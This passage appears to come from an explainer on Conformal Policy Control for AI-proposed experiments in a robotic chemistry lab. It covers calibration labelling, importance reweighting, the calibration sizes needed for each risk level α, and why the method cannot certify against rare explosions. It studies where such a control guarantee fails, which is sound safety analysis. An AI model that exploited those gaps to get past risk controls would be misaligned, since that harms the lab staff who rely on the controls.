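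If a violation is a failed synthesis, the laboratory can easily label proposals by running the reactions and measuring the yields, but it can't label explosions that way. A chemist or a program could label the proposals without running them, but the method would then limit only the dangers that the labeller recognizes. Reweighting also can't reveal a hazard absent from the calibration data. If none of the ten hydride proposals in the earlier example had been dangerous, counting each of them 60 times would still have given zero, and only the w_max term would have allowed for an unseen danger.

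Like VALID, the method needs the probability of each complete proposal, here under both policies. Providers of commercial models may not reveal these probabilities. Statistical methods can estimate their ratio from samples, but the estimation errors void the guarantee.

The largest obstacle for serious hazards is the size of α. A cap raises the lowest α that the method can certify. If the largest weight is c and all the calibration data come from the reference policy, the other weights add up to about n, so certifying a level α takes at least c(1 − α)/α labelled proposals. The table assumes that none of these proposals was dangerous.

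| Limit on average loss (α) | Labelled proposals needed for the reference policy itself | Needed if the largest weight is 50 | Violations allowed per 1,000 experiments, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 200 | 200 |
| 1% | 99 | 4,950 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 49,950 | 1 |
| One in a million | 999,999 | About 50 million | 0.001 |

With too few labelled proposals, the software falls back on the reference policy, whose safety the laboratory has only assumed.

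The targets in the design experiments were 20% or higher. In a campaign of 912 experiments, like Liverpool's, α = 20% would allow about 182 violations on average. A laboratory might accept that many failed syntheses for faster progress, but it couldn't accept even one serious explosion. It could still use Conformal Policy Control inside a verified set to limit failed reactions, blocked needles and solids that the robot can't dispense. A few hundred past experiments could be enough to calibrate for those.
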